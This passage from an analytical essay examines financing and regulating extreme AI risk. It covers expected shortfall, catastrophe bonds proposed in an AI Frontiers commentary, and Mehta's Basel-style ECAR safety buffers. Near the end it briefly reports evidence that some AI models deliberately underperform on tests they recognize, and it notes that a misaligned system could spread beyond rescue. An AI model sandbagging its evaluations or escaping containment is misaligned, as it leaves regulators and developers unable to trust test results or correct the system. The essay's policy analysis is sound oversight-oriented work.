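| 99% ES for society | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 99% ES for the developer | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The developer ranks the smaller disaster first whether it uses expected loss or ES. Changing the risk measure doesn't help, because every harm above $50 billion costs the company the same. Someone has to measure the harm to everyone else. The table also assumes that the developer pays for all the harm it can afford, but courts have barely begun to decide when AI companies are liable. Nagaraj and Lee find a related problem among organizations whose systems can infect one another. Each organization invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage that organization could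 spread to the others.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the money would go toward the damages and the investors would lose it. An independent index of safety practices would set part of the return, so careful developers would pay less.

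AI Frontiers assumes a yearly expected loss of 2% of the money invested. Investors would want several times that because the risk is new and poorly understood, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. The commentary suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, partly because regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

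These sums are small compared with the potential losses. The Delphi panel set its financial threshold for a catastrophe at $100 billion, and $500 million would cover half a percent of that. The incentive to reduce risk is also weak at first, because a developer that halved its expected loss would save about $5 million a year, while the large developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

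The 2% figure is a guess, since no record of large AI losses exists. The event that releases the money is also hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but may not match the harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame, but it makes careful developers share the cost of others' mistakes. An AI catastrophe would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so investors who own those shares would lose twice. The commentary suggests they could bet against technology stocks at the same time.

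AI Frontiers also claims that the bonds would make extinction less likely. They might do so indirectly, if the index rewards practices that prevent disasters of every size. But investors can lose only what they invested. They would lose the same $500 million in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so above that amount the bond's price would reflect only how likely the disaster is. The market would then repeat the defect of VaR at a higher threshold. If investors refused to buy, AI Frontiers would take that as a sign that the danger may be greater than developers assume. But investors might also refuse because the trigger is unclear or because they already own too many AI shares.

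### Mehta's safety buffers

Governments can also require safeguards directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes Basel-style rules for AI that developers use inside their own companies. Developers with riskier models would have to accept tighter controls and more outside testing, much as riskier banks must hold more capital.

Three measures determine the requirements. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less credit for testers who work for the developer or have limited access. Another scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The third, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), represents how much damage a misaligned model could do:

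ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations. Its autonomy is probably 0.70 but could be 0.85, and its reach is probably 0.15 but could be 0.25. The best estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25 and put the agent in the strictest tier, above 5 × 10^25. The agent also has too few hours of testing and too low a safety score. The developer must therefore isolate the agent further, stop it from changing the company's software, add no new users and pay for independent tests.

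Despite its name, ECAR is closer to a measure of exposure, like the total amount a bank has lent, than a measure of tail risk. It contains no probability, confidence level or distribution of losses. Taking the upper figures allows for uncertainty about the inputs, but doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes would be. Even as a measure of exposure, ECAR may miss some of the worst cases. A model with almost no reach can help one terrorist design a pathogen that kills millions. Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, so that an isolated one doesn't count as harmless, but the score would still depend heavily on how many people and systems use the model.

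ECAR works better as a charge for risks that nobody can model. A developer that reveals little about its system gets a wider range of possible values and therefore faces stricter controls.

Developers could also game the measure. If the company in the example split its agent's work between two copies, each with half the reach, each copy would have an ECAR of 3.2 × 10^25 and fall below the top tier, though together they could do as much damage as before. A regulator can prevent this by adding up all of a company's systems, and Mehta proposes extra requirements based on a developer's total size. Making the requirements rise gradually with ECAR would also help, because the two copies would then face the same total requirements as the original agent.

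Banks have long chosen favorable assumptions for their own models, so the Basel Committee set a floor. A bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets, which determines how much capital it must hold, can't fall below 72.5% of the result from the standard formula. Mehta's version combines standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach with outside audits and publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one. The exact floor would matter, because if regulators copied the 72.5%, the developer in the example could still avoid the strictest tier by reporting 4.6 × 10^25.

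Mehta prefers thresholds that move with the industry, because developers find it harder to plan releases around them. But with a moving threshold, an agent can leave the top tier without becoming any safer. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous, the autonomy score of the agent in the example would halve, and its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, which is below the top tier. Mehta also wants requirements to tighten when capabilities advance quickly, which could offset the drop, but only if the regulator gets the adjustment right. Fixed limits on particular dangerous abilities, which Mehta keeps as an additional trigger, don't have this weakness.

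AI models may distort their own test results, a problem bank examiners don't have with bonds. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognize.

Mehta's thresholds are illustrative, and the paper includes no experiments. Mehta acknowledges that the system might create false confidence, since nobody can audit AI capability the way accountants audit a balance sheet. Unlike bank capital, which covers a loss whatever its cause, even an unforeseen one, the buffers of isolation and testing help only against the failures they block or reveal. If the buffers fail in banking, central banks can supply emergency cash, but Mehta points out that no comparable rescue exists once a misaligned AI system has spread.
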